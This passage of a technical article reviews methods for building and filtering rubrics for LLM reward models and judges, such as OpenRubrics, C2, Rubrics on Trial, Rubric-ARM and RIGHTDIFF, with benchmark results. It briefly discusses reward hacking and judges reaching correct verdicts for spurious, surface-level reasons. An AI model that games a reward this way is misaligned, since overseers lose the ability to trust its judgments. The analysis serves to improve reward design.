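| With rubric | 70.2% | 62.7% | 65.5% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 57.5% |
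| With rubric | 76.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% | 77.4% | 61.2% |
| With rubric | 78.3% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |

The smallest gains are uncertain. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own rubric scored 79.2% on HPDv3 instead of 78.3%, a difference about half the size of the 1.7-point gain in the table.

The rubric did little to correct a more serious fault, the model's sensitivity to image order. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred image 84.5% of the time when the images were in their original order but only 49.9% of the time after the researchers swapped them. With the rubric, the figures were 86.0% and 54.4%. They rose to 90.1% and 79.8% when the researchers also gave the model examples of human preferences with reasons. Those reasons apparently contained much that the model had not inferred on its own.

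The researchers also used the rubric to train image models. The judge compared two images from the model, and the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser a penalty of 0.1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the image generator FLUX.1-dev improved from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects and attributes. An image editor improved much less, from 4.35 to 4.43 on the benchmark ImgEdit.

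### Finding the differences before naming them

All of these methods depend on a language model to guess why a response won, so they may never test an explanation that doesn't occur to the model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, reverse the order. They find recurring differences between responses statistically, and only then ask a model to describe them:

1. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, and the method subtracts one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to represent these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
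2. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model labels 300 other pairs from the description alone. The description stays only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The labels aren't used until step 3, so developers can run steps 1 and 2 before paying anyone to label the pairs, and check which preferences the dataset could measure. If both responses in every pair use bullet points, for example, the labels can't show whether raters like them. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differ mostly in content.

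On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request had the strongest effect, lowering a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the most affected labels and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Relabeling raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, far below chance, to 46.2%, and hardly changed the other scores.

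Each feature needs a closer look before it becomes a criterion. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The right criterion would be "stay on topic", since a rule against mentioning sustainability would harm answers to questions about it.

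Community Alignment also includes some raters' explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features evidently capture some of the raters' stated reasons, though four broad descriptions will often match by chance.

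Movva and colleagues also compared their top ten features from each of five datasets with ten principles per dataset from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 in each group, 43 features and 28 principles significantly predicted the labels. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and tends to find broader principles, so the two methods complement each other.

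The main weakness of the statistical approach is that text embeddings probably don't show whether an answer is correct. The team therefore removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Yet about half of the written justifications in HelpSteer3 mention correctness. A developer who relied on this method alone could conclude that raters care mostly about style and tone.

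A language model's internal activations may contain more of this information. *SparseRM* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to the activations of Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Of the ten features most closely linked to preference, four were about whether statements were correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does something similar inside a reward model. It uses GPT-4o to name each feature from the texts that activate it, then checks whether the feature is associated with preferred or rejected responses. These features describe what a model detects, so someone still has to turn them into criteria that a judge can apply.

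### Criteria for groups and individuals

A single list of criteria for a whole dataset hides disagreements between raters, just as a majority label does. One solution is to derive a separate list for each group of raters. Findeis and colleagues tried this on two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. Earlier research had found that group A ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually highly and group B ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The resulting lists suggested that group A valued concise answers and group B often wanted more detail.

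| Labels | No constitution | Group A's constitution | Group B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

This doesn't establish that the groups have different tastes. The researchers used only pairs in which Mistral-7b won for group A and Llama-2-7b lost for group B, and tested each constitution on the pairs it came from. Any rule that detects Mistral-7b's style would therefore predict group A's labels well, whatever the participants' reasons. Comparing the groups' choices between the same responses would be a better test. Findeis and colleagues also warn that people could pick the explanation of a group's preferences that confirms a prejudice.

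They also derived personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, from 12 and 9 comparisons. Agreement rose from 83.3% to 93.1% for the first user and from 88.9% to 94.4% for the second. With so few comparisons, these gains amount to about one more correct choice for the first user and half a choice for the second, averaged over repeated runs.

Movva and colleagues need less data from each person because they keep one list of features for everyone and adjust only the weights. A rater's weight for a feature starts at the dataset average and moves away from it as that rater makes more choices. In Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one weight for each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other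 choices by about 1%.

The gain is small, but developers can choose which preferences to personalise. For example, they could let users have paragraphs instead of bullet points but leave the weights on political features unchanged, so that the model doesn't just repeat users' opinions back to them.

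## Filtering out criteria that do not explain the preference

A language model's explanations of why a response was preferred are sometimes wrong, so most teams test each rubric before training on it. They check that a judge using the rubric picks the response labelled as chosen, which researchers call preference-label consistency. This test takes little compute and removes some bad rubrics, but it passes many that have nothing to do with the preference.

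### The filter in OpenRubrics

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues give the judge the whole rubric and have it compare every pair of responses to a prompt. If $P_i$ is the set of pairs for prompt $i$, $\ell$ the label and $\hat{\ell}$ the judge's choice, the rubric passes when

$$\text{Acc}_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{(a,b) \in P_i} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{\ell}_{(a,b)} = \ell_{(a,b)}\right] \ge \tau, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

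The bracket is 1 when the judge agrees with the label and 0 otherwise, so the judge has to agree on at least half the pairs. The team then keeps the rubric only for the pairs the judge got right.

A ranked list of four responses contains six pairs, but an ordinary preference dataset has only one pair per prompt. The filter then depends on a single judgment, so the accuracy is either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as 0.1 or 1. OpenRubrics usually has one pair per prompt because most of its sources supply one best and one worst response. CDRRM's filter also relies on one judgment of one pair.

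Longer lists hardly make the filter stricter. If a judge is right 75% of the time and makes six independent judgments, it gets at least three right 96% of the time. A given pair survives if the judge gets it right and also gets at least three of the six right, which happens 74% of the time, compared with 75% when it is the only pair.

It is safer to check rubrics with a different model from the one that wrote them, because a model that mistakes layout for quality when writing a rubric will probably make the same mistake when applying it. The OpenRubrics paper describes the same model doing both, but its settings list GPT-4.1-Mini for writing the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for the judgments.

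### Why irrelevant rubrics pass

The filter doesn't account for what the judge would have chosen without the rubric. Suppose a judge with no rubric picks the chosen response in 75% of pairs, which is realistic, since the 8-billion-parameter judge in CDRRM averaged 76.4%. An irrelevant rubric that doesn't change the judge's choice passes whenever the judge was already right, so 75% of such rubrics pass.

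Suppose 600 of 1,000 rubrics are irrelevant and the other 400 raise the judge's accuracy to 90%. The filter keeps 450 irrelevant rubrics and 360 useful ones, so the irrelevant share falls only from 60% to 56%. Easy pairs make the problem worse, because if the judge is right about 90% of them without a rubric, 90% of irrelevant rubrics pass.

Judges often ignore rubrics. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a rubric changed a judge's confidence in the right answer, and found that most rubrics written by the judge's own base model barely changed it. In a more extreme test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The judge kept its original verdict in 83.2% of cases for Gemma's responses and 67.8% for LLaMA's. These were verdicts on single responses, but a judge that behaved this way on pairs would often pass both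 a rubric and its opposite.

Bad rubrics that do influence the judge can also pass. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate rubrics for 300 difficult RM-Bench pairs by how well they captured the prompt's intent and separated the two responses. They then measured the accuracy of two trained judges:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
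| Rated high | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With one pair per prompt, these accuracies are also the filter's pass rates. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the filter would keep about half of the low-rated rubrics and discard a quarter of the high-rated ones.

### Stronger tests

The most direct improvement is to judge each pair with and without the rubric. An irrelevant rubric changes no verdicts, so it gets no credit, and the comparison also reveals harmful rubrics. In OpenRubrics, rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini raised the average accuracy of a Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judge from 64.9% to 71.3% over ten benchmark sets. But two parts of RewardBench 2 account for about 70% of the net gain, and on the easier chat pairs in RewardBench, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

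Small gains need a significance test. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares versions of a rubric with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the verdicts that changed. Suppose a new version corrects 12 verdicts out of 100 but makes 4 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by eight points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Testing on unseen pairs shows whether a rubric explains more than the pair it came from. In the example above, an irrelevant rubric would pass all five independent new pairs only 24% of the time. A useful rubric with 90% accuracy would pass all five only 59% of the time, so comparing accuracy with the no-rubric figure is better than requiring a perfect record. A rubric for one prompt needs to be tested on new responses to that prompt, and a general principle needs to be tested on other prompts.

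*Rubricon* gets its test responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and removes criteria that the weaker model's responses pass more often. When it looks for criteria to add, it also skips any that every sample response passes, since these can't distinguish the samples. Developers should exempt hard rules stated in the prompt, such as the 80-word limit that both burst-pipe responses met.

Requiring the right verdict with the responses in both orders catches rubrics that pass because the judge favours whichever response comes first. In the OpenRubrics formula, the better response comes first in every pair. If the judge sees them in that order, a strong enough bias towards the first response would let almost any rubric pass. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both orders with three versions of the judging instructions, so each judge gives six verdicts per item. Swapping the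 order doesn't catch an irrelevant rubric if the judge would pick the right response in both orders without it.

All of these tests can be applied to a whole rubric, but the rubric can then pass because of one good criterion even if several others are bad. To find the bad ones, developers can remove one criterion at a time and see whether the judge's verdict or confidence changes. This method can make important criteria look useless. In the pipe example, either factual accuracy or advice for the same night is enough to favour response A, so removing just one of them changes nothing.

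Shapley values, which *Rubrics Carry the Standard* applies to checklists, solve this by averaging a criterion's contribution over every order in which the criteria could be added. If the judge is wrong without a rubric and either criterion alone would correct it, each gets half the credit. But a rule requiring connected prose would also favor A, and adding it to the rubric would give each of the three criteria a third of the credit. Removal tests can identify criteria that don't affect the verdict, but not those that lead the judge to the right verdict for a bad reason.

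### Criteria that merely describe the winner

Label leakage occurs when a model that knows which response won writes a criterion that merely describes that response. For the pipe prompt, an obvious example is "The response recommends leaving the taps on outside walls dripping." A judge applying this criterion would confidently choose A whichever response came first, but only because A happens to include that advice. A consistency filter is more likely to keep this criterion than a sounder one, such as "gives advice that is specific enough to act on", because the judge is more likely to disagree with the label when applying the sounder one.

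OpenRubrics is exposed to this problem because its instructions label the two responses as chosen and rejected. Its ban on topic-specific content rules out the criterion about taps but not the one about connected prose. The RubricBench experts, RIGHTDIFF's teacher model and Liu and Wang's ReVeR all write the rubric without seeing the responses, which guards against what Zhang and colleagues call "response-aware leakage".

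Developers can find narrow leaks, such as the criterion about taps, by testing the rubrics on unseen responses, since other sound answers would fail that criterion. Broad leaks, such as the preference for connected prose, only show up on other prompts, in this case ones where the better response uses headings. Developers can also reverse the labels and generate the rubrics again. If the new rubrics lead the judge to pick the originally rejected response almost as often as the old ones led it to pick the chosen response, the rubrics mostly reflect the labels.

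### CDRRM's masking study

Leakage also affects how to read the deletion experiment behind CDRRM's claim that existing rubrics are redundant. Liu and colleagues retrained the judge with one to three criteria missing from each rubric. Validation accuracy was 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37% in the three deletion conditions, compared with 95.65% for complete rubrics. (The paper's table labels these conditions 0, 1 and 2, although its text describes one to three deletions.) The largest change was 0.42 points, and accuracy didn't fall steadily as more criteria were removed, so the differences may just be variation between training runs.

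The study shows that a judge can learn to predict these labels from incomplete rubrics. But four or more criteria usually remained, and any of them could have decided the comparison. If several criteria in the full rubric described the preferred response, the judge would need only one of them to remain to identify it.

The high accuracy would fit that explanation. The team's finished 8B judge averages 87.0% on public benchmarks, where the rubric generator doesn't know the winner, though the benchmarks may be harder. If the validation pairs were passed through a consistency filter, that would also raise the accuracy on them, because the filter removes pairs on which the judge and the label disagree.

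It would help to train two control judges, one without criteria and one with rubrics from unrelated prompts. If both also reached 95%, the original judge wasn't relying on the content of its rubrics. Even if the criteria really were redundant in this test, that wouldn't make them safe to delete from a reward, because the reward also has to score new responses.

### C2: separating helpful from misleading rubrics

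Kawabata and Sugawara build the comparison with and without a rubric into their training data. C2, which appeared in April 2026, needs only preference labels. A model sees the prompt and both responses, but not the label, and writes 16 rubrics made up of yes/no questions. The same model then acts as the judge. Its margin is the logarithm of the probability it gives the chosen response, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the rejected one:

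$$m = \log p(\text{chosen}) - \log p(\text{rejected})$$

A positive margin means that the judge favours the right response. If $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric and $m(r)$ the margin with rubric $r$, the rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. Suppose that the judge gives the chosen response a 60% probability without a rubric, a margin of 0.41:

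| Probability with the rubric | Margin | Consistency filter | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | Passes | Helpful |
| 55% | 0.20 | Passes | Neither |
| 30% | −0.85 | Fails | Misleading |

A consistency filter would keep the second rubric even though it lowered the judge's confidence in the right answer. If the judge starts out wrong, a rubric must change its verdict to count as helpful, or raise its confidence in the wrong answer to count as misleading.

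For each pair, the researchers kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. With up to five more rounds of sampling, they found both for 4,903 of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs using Tulu3-8B, and for 4,648 using Qwen3-8B. For more than nine in ten pairs, each model could therefore write rubrics that led it to choose either response.

Hiding the preference label prevents the generator from deliberately describing the winner, but some rubrics will still describe it by luck, so choosing the strongest of 16 can reintroduce leakage. Training on thousands of pairs should reduce this problem because, without the label, the generator can only learn what tends to help across many pairs. Training would not remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as one in UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings.

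The researchers train the generator with DPO, using the helpful rubric as the chosen output and the misleading one as the rejected output. They train the judge with GRPO to call a rubric helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. When the finished judge calls a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench:

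| Method | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| With rubrics from its own base model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| With rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

C2 works as well for Qwen3-8B as rubrics from a model four times the size, but for the weaker Tulu3-8B it brings only a fifth of the improvement that those rubrics do. C2 also generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text as the judge without rubrics. When that judge used the same amount of computation and took a majority vote, C2 still led by about two points or more on RewardBench.

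Removing the misleading rubrics from the training data lowered the Qwen3-8B version's score on three of the benchmarks from 83.5% to 80.7%, a larger drop than from removing either the trained generator or the judge's ability to reject rubrics. That ability matters most when rubrics are poor. When 90% of the rubrics in a test were low-rated, C2 scored 70%, compared with 52% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge.

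The researchers also inspected 80 rubrics from the base Qwen3-8B model and 80 from the C2 generator, without knowing which was which:

| Fault | Base model | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a key constraint | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Includes irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Too vague to apply | 33.8% | 5.0% |
| Demands more than the prompt does | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| No fault found | 35.0% | 52.5% |

C2 halved the share of rubrics with irrelevant criteria, but nearly half of its rubrics still had some fault. The number of rubrics with excessive demands rose from 10 to 15, which could be chance. The researchers attribute the increase to training that rewards sharper distinctions between responses. That is plausible, because an invented rule such as a ban on headings often separates two responses very well.

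### Rubrics on Trial: editing responses to test a criterion

Existing pairs differ in many ways, so even a good test on them can credit the wrong criterion. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, create pairs that isolate one criterion. They start with an empty rubric and use no preference labels. A model proposes a criterion, and two pairs of responses test it:

1. **First pair.** A model writes a response that meets the new criterion and all those already accepted. It then makes the smallest edit that breaks the new criterion.
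2. **Second pair.** A model writes the best response it can that breaks the new criterion but meets the others. It then makes the smallest edit that satisfies the new criterion.

A judge that sees only the task and the responses compares each pair twice. The criterion joins the rubric only if, in both pairs, the judge at least once prefers the response that meets it and never prefers the other. The model can also split an existing criterion into narrower ones, which go through the same test. The process runs for up to ten rounds.

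One of the team's examples shows why the second pair is necessary. The question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. The first pair starts with a response that factorises the wrong options and then explains why 29 is prime. Editing it to break the criterion removes all the reasoning and leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the judge prefers the original. The second pair starts with a good one-step answer, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps makes it no better, so the judge rates the pair a tie and the criterion fails.

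The same test would probably reject the rule about headings in the pipe example, because removing the headings from an accurate answer would leave the advice just as good.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how much a criterion could improve a policy. Take the responses that meet the current rubric. Let $p$ be the share that already meet the new criterion, and $\Delta$ the difference in average quality between those and the rest. If training makes the policy meet every criterion and otherwise changes it as little as possible, the gain in average quality is

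$$(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If $\Delta$ is 10 points, adding the criterion gains one point when 90% of responses already meet it and eight points when only 20% do. This assumes that training does not lead to reward hacking.

Comparing responses is a much better way to detect a harmful criterion than reading the rubrics. In one test, a model added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 reference rubrics from HealthBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the original as better only 40% of the time from reading the two versions, perhaps because the altered one looked more thorough. When it compared responses written to satisfy each version, it was right 91% of the time.

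The team then tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of preference pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini checking every response against each criterion:

| How the rubric was made | Average preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written in one step | 71.1% |
| Revised by comparing rubric texts | 74.3% |
| Revised using the first pair only | 76.1% |
| Revised using the second pair only | 77.3% |
| Revised using both pairs | 79.2% |

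The generator from OpenRubrics scored 67.0% in the same comparison, below one-step rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This score is weak evidence about the OpenRubrics consistency filter, because the OpenRubrics generator is a much smaller model and its rubrics were designed for a judge that compares two responses side by side.

Rubrics on Trial doesn't explain why a particular rater made a choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes the criteria, writes and edits the responses, and picks the winners, so a criterion survives if that model judges that it improves an answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be wrong about responses it can't verify, such as complex code. To filter criteria derived from human preferences, developers could keep the edited pairs but have the original raters compare a sample of them.

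*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses expert rubrics as the reference instead. When the researchers edited responses to fail a generated rubric, the responses also lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met. But when they edited responses to pass every generated criterion, only rubrics from Opus-5 produced a statistically significant gain on the expert rubric (11%). A criterion can therefore detect a damaged response well but be a poor guide to improving one, so developers who plan to train on a rubric should test edits in both directions.

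## Training a rubric generator and a judge

Filtering leaves thousands of prompts, each with a pair of responses and a rubric that led a judge to pick the labelled winner. OpenRubrics, CDRRM and RIGHTDIFF used such data to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which write and apply rubrics without help from the large models that produced the examples.

### Rubric-RM: one model writes, another judges

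Rubric-RM, the system that Liu and colleagues trained on OpenRubrics, consists of two separately trained copies of Qwen3-8B. The generator learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, although GPT-4.1-Mini had both responses in view when it wrote the training rubrics. The judge receives the prompt, both responses and the rubric, and learns to reproduce the explanation and verdict that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave. If $x$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the responses, and $v$ the text of the verdict, training minimises

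$$L_{\text{generator}} = -\sum_t \log p(R_t \mid x, R_{<t}), \qquad L_{\text{judge}} = -\sum_t \log p(v_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, R, v_{<t})$$

Each term measures how low a probability the model assigned to the next token (roughly a word) of its target text, so both models learn by imitating their target texts.

Because the generator needs only the prompt, developers can generate one rubric per prompt and reuse it for any number of responses. But some of the training rubrics contain criteria that nobody could predict from the prompt. For example, nothing in the burst-pipe question suggests that the winning response was in connected prose. The generator can only learn how often such criteria occur in general.

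The table compares Rubric-RM with its untrained base model, RM-R1-7B (the strongest competing model of similar size, which reasons before giving a verdict), and the two models that supplied Rubric-RM's training examples. PPE-IFEval and FollowBench test instruction following.

| Preference accuracy | Qwen3-8B, untrained | RM-R1-7B | Rubric-RM-8B | Teacher models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-IFEval | 57.0% | 55.2% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
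| FollowBench | 71.3% | 56.3% | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| RM-Bench, chat part | 63.9% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 60.8% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| Average of all ten test sets | 57.7% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues report an 8.4% improvement, meaning 8.4 percentage points (70.1% versus 61.7%). Most of the gain comes from instruction following. Rubric-RM leads RM-R1-7B by only 1.8 points on HelpSteer3, where people labelled the pairs, and by only 1.5 on the chat part of RM-Bench. A 4-billion-parameter version averages 68.4%, so model size matters little here. Taking the majority of five verdicts raises the 8B model to 73.0%, slightly above what its teachers score with a single verdict.

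The team credits the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model to contrastive generation and consistency filtering. The experiment cannot separate their effects from those of fine-tuning in general, which also taught the two models the task, the output format and some of what their teachers knew. Isolating the effect of contrast would require training a second generator on rubrics that GPT-4.1-Mini wrote from the same prompts without seeing any responses. The February 2026 version of the paper does not include this ablation.

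### Rubric-ARM: learning from the verdict

Imitation training weights every token equally. A generator that reproduces seven criteria word for word but leaves out the decisive one scores well, and so does a judge that copies the explanation but names the wrong winner. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains both models on whether the final verdict is right. Its system, Rubric-ARM, treats the rubric as a latent action, an intermediate step that has no correct answer of its own and whose value depends on the verdict it leads to.

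1. **Warm-up.** Both models first learn by imitation from existing rubrics and judgments, as in Rubric-RM.
2. **Judge.** The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge trains with GRPO and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, plus a smaller formal reward for addressing every criterion. The order of the responses is random.
3. **Generator.** Now the judge stays fixed. The generator writes several rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not.
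4. **Repeat.** Each round uses a fresh part of the OpenRubrics data.

The generator's reward uses the same test as the consistency filter, but GRPO stops irrelevant rubrics from getting credit for easy comparisons. If the judge picks the right response whatever the rubric, every rubric in the group earns 1, none beats the average, and the pair provides no training signal. A bad criterion that happens to favour the winner, such as the one about connected prose, still gets credit.

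Xu and colleagues alternate between training the rubric generator and the judge because each model has trouble learning while the other keeps changing. They train the judge first because its training signal is less noisy. Suppose one rubric leads the judge to the right verdict 90% of the time and another 50%. With a fixed rubric that gives the right verdict with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the first rubric and 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 on average. When the generator is training, the rubric also varies, which adds 0.04. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for the gradients that update the models, provided the generator's gradients are not too much smaller than the judge's. The proof shows that the judge's updates are steadier early in training, but not that training the judge first produces a better final system. The generator also has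 to learn from the extra variation between rubrics.

The reported average gain on reward-model benchmarks is 4.7%. In a later comparison by Liu and Wang, Rubric-ARM averages 66.3% over eleven test sets and Rubric-RM averages 63.9%.

### Rubric-ARROW: scoring one response at a time

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM can only compare two responses, but GRPO is simplest to use with a score for each response. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested separate scoring with the two models that taught Rubric-RM. Their accuracy fell from 71.3% when the judge compared responses side by side to 42.1% when it scored each one on its own. Ties probably explain much of the drop, since five equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only six different scores.

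Rubric-ARROW replaces the yes or no with the judge's confidence. For criterion $k$, the score is

$$d_k = p_k(\text{true}) - p_k(\text{false})$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the judge gives to the words "true" and "false" at the point where it states its verdict. If it is 95% sure that one response explains a mechanism clearly and 60% sure about another, and the rest of the probability goes to "false", the scores are 0.90 and 0.20 instead of a tie. This makes sense for principles but less for hard rules. A 79-word answer to the pipe question meets the 80-word limit just as fully as a 53-word answer, but a judge that counts badly will be less sure of it and give it a lower score.

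Preference labels don't contain scores, so Jiang and colleagues had to turn comparisons into a reward for a judge that sees one response at a time. The judge scores each response several times. Each score gets a reward of 1 if comparing it with the other response's average puts the chosen response ahead, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chosen response gets 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 (average 0.5), and the rejected one gets 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 (average 0.4). Three of the chosen response's scores are above 0.4, and three of the rejected response's are below 0.5, so six of the eight scores get a reward of 1 and the average reward is 0.75.

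Comparing with an average makes the reward less dependent on luck. If the true gap between the responses is $\Delta$ and the scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a score falls on the right side is

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of scores per response and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, this chance is 76% with one score per response and 81% with four, and it can't exceed 84% however many there are.

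Jiang and colleagues train the generator and judge in alternation, as in Rubric-ARM. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, minus a penalty for length and repetition. GPT-5-mini labels the warm-up data, and training after that needs only preference pairs. They report a 3.0% improvement over strong baselines.

### RIGHTDIFF: rewarding the right reasons

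A judge rewarded for correct verdicts gets the same reward whether it based its verdict on the factual error in the pipe example or on the headings. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters when they trained RIGHTDIFF. They first trained the model on 50,000 examples written by the teacher. For reinforcement learning, they chose 5,000 difficult pairs, which the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

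Each of these pairs has a list of reference reasons, made up of the material differences and criteria from the teacher's own evaluation. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, matches the claims in RIGHTDIFF's answer to this list and gives each match a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If there are $K$ reference reasons, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is correct}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matches}} s$$

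If claims match three of four reference reasons, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a correct verdict earns a reward of 2.4/4, or 0.6. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. Two restrictions make the reward harder to exploit. Each claim can match only one reference reason, so a vague remark about quality can't count several times. With four reference reasons, only the first four claims count, so listing more doesn't increase the reward.

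Because the reward varies even among correct answers, it also gives GRPO something to learn from when all eight attempts reach the right verdict.

Chen and colleagues trained the same 8B model with several versions of the reward. Spurious correctness means correct verdicts that the reference reasons don't support.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
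|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict plus reasons, added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Full reward without the limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full reward without one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled spurious correctness. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on RewardBench, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the problem. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on RM-Bench, where the wrong response can be longer or better formatted than the right one. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the model had started to rely on surface features.

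The drop to 5.1% is weaker evidence that the full reward helps than the RM-Bench scores, which don't depend on the reference reasons. Chen and colleagues describe those reasons as verified by humans, but a language model wrote them, and people supplied at most the preference labels used to filter them. The full reward also trains the model to give the kind of reasons the measure counts, so part of the improvement comes from imitating the teacher. The verdict-only model listed fewer differences, so it had fewer chances to match a reference.

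The result also raises a concern about Rubric-ARM, whose generator and judge both learn mainly from the verdict. A rubric can earn the reward without stating the real reason for a preference, as long as it leads the judge to the right verdict.

### Whether the generator should see the responses

These systems disagree about what the rubric writer needs to know:

| System | Source of the first training rubrics | What the generator sees when judging | How the judge works |
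|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | Labelled pairs | Prompt | Pairwise |
| Rubric-ARM | Labelled pairs | Prompt | Pairwise |
| Rubric-ARROW | Labelled pairs | Prompt | Pointwise |
| CDRRM | Profiles of both responses | Prompt and both responses | Pairwise |
| RIGHTDIFF | Differences between the responses | Prompt and both responses | Pairwise |
| ReVeR | Prompt | Prompt | Pointwise |

The argument for showing the generator both responses is that a preference is relative. Chen and colleagues argue that a few differences usually decide a comparison, and that nobody can know which ones without reading the responses. Response B to the pipe prompt, for example, gets the physics of freezing backwards. Someone who has read it can write a rule about that error, while someone who has read only the prompt would have to guess that a response might make it.

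CDRRM has the strongest results among these methods. Liu and colleagues trained its rubric generator on just 3,000 examples and paired it first with an untrained judge, then with a judge trained on another 3,000 examples. BR-RM, a model of the same size, reasons without a rubric, and INF-ORM is a conventional reward model that outputs a single score.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
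|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 91.4% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| BR-RM, 8B | 91.0% | 85.0% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| CDRRM, 8B, untrained judge | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| CDRRM, 8B, trained judge | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| CDRRM, 14B, trained judge | 92.8% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 88.3% |

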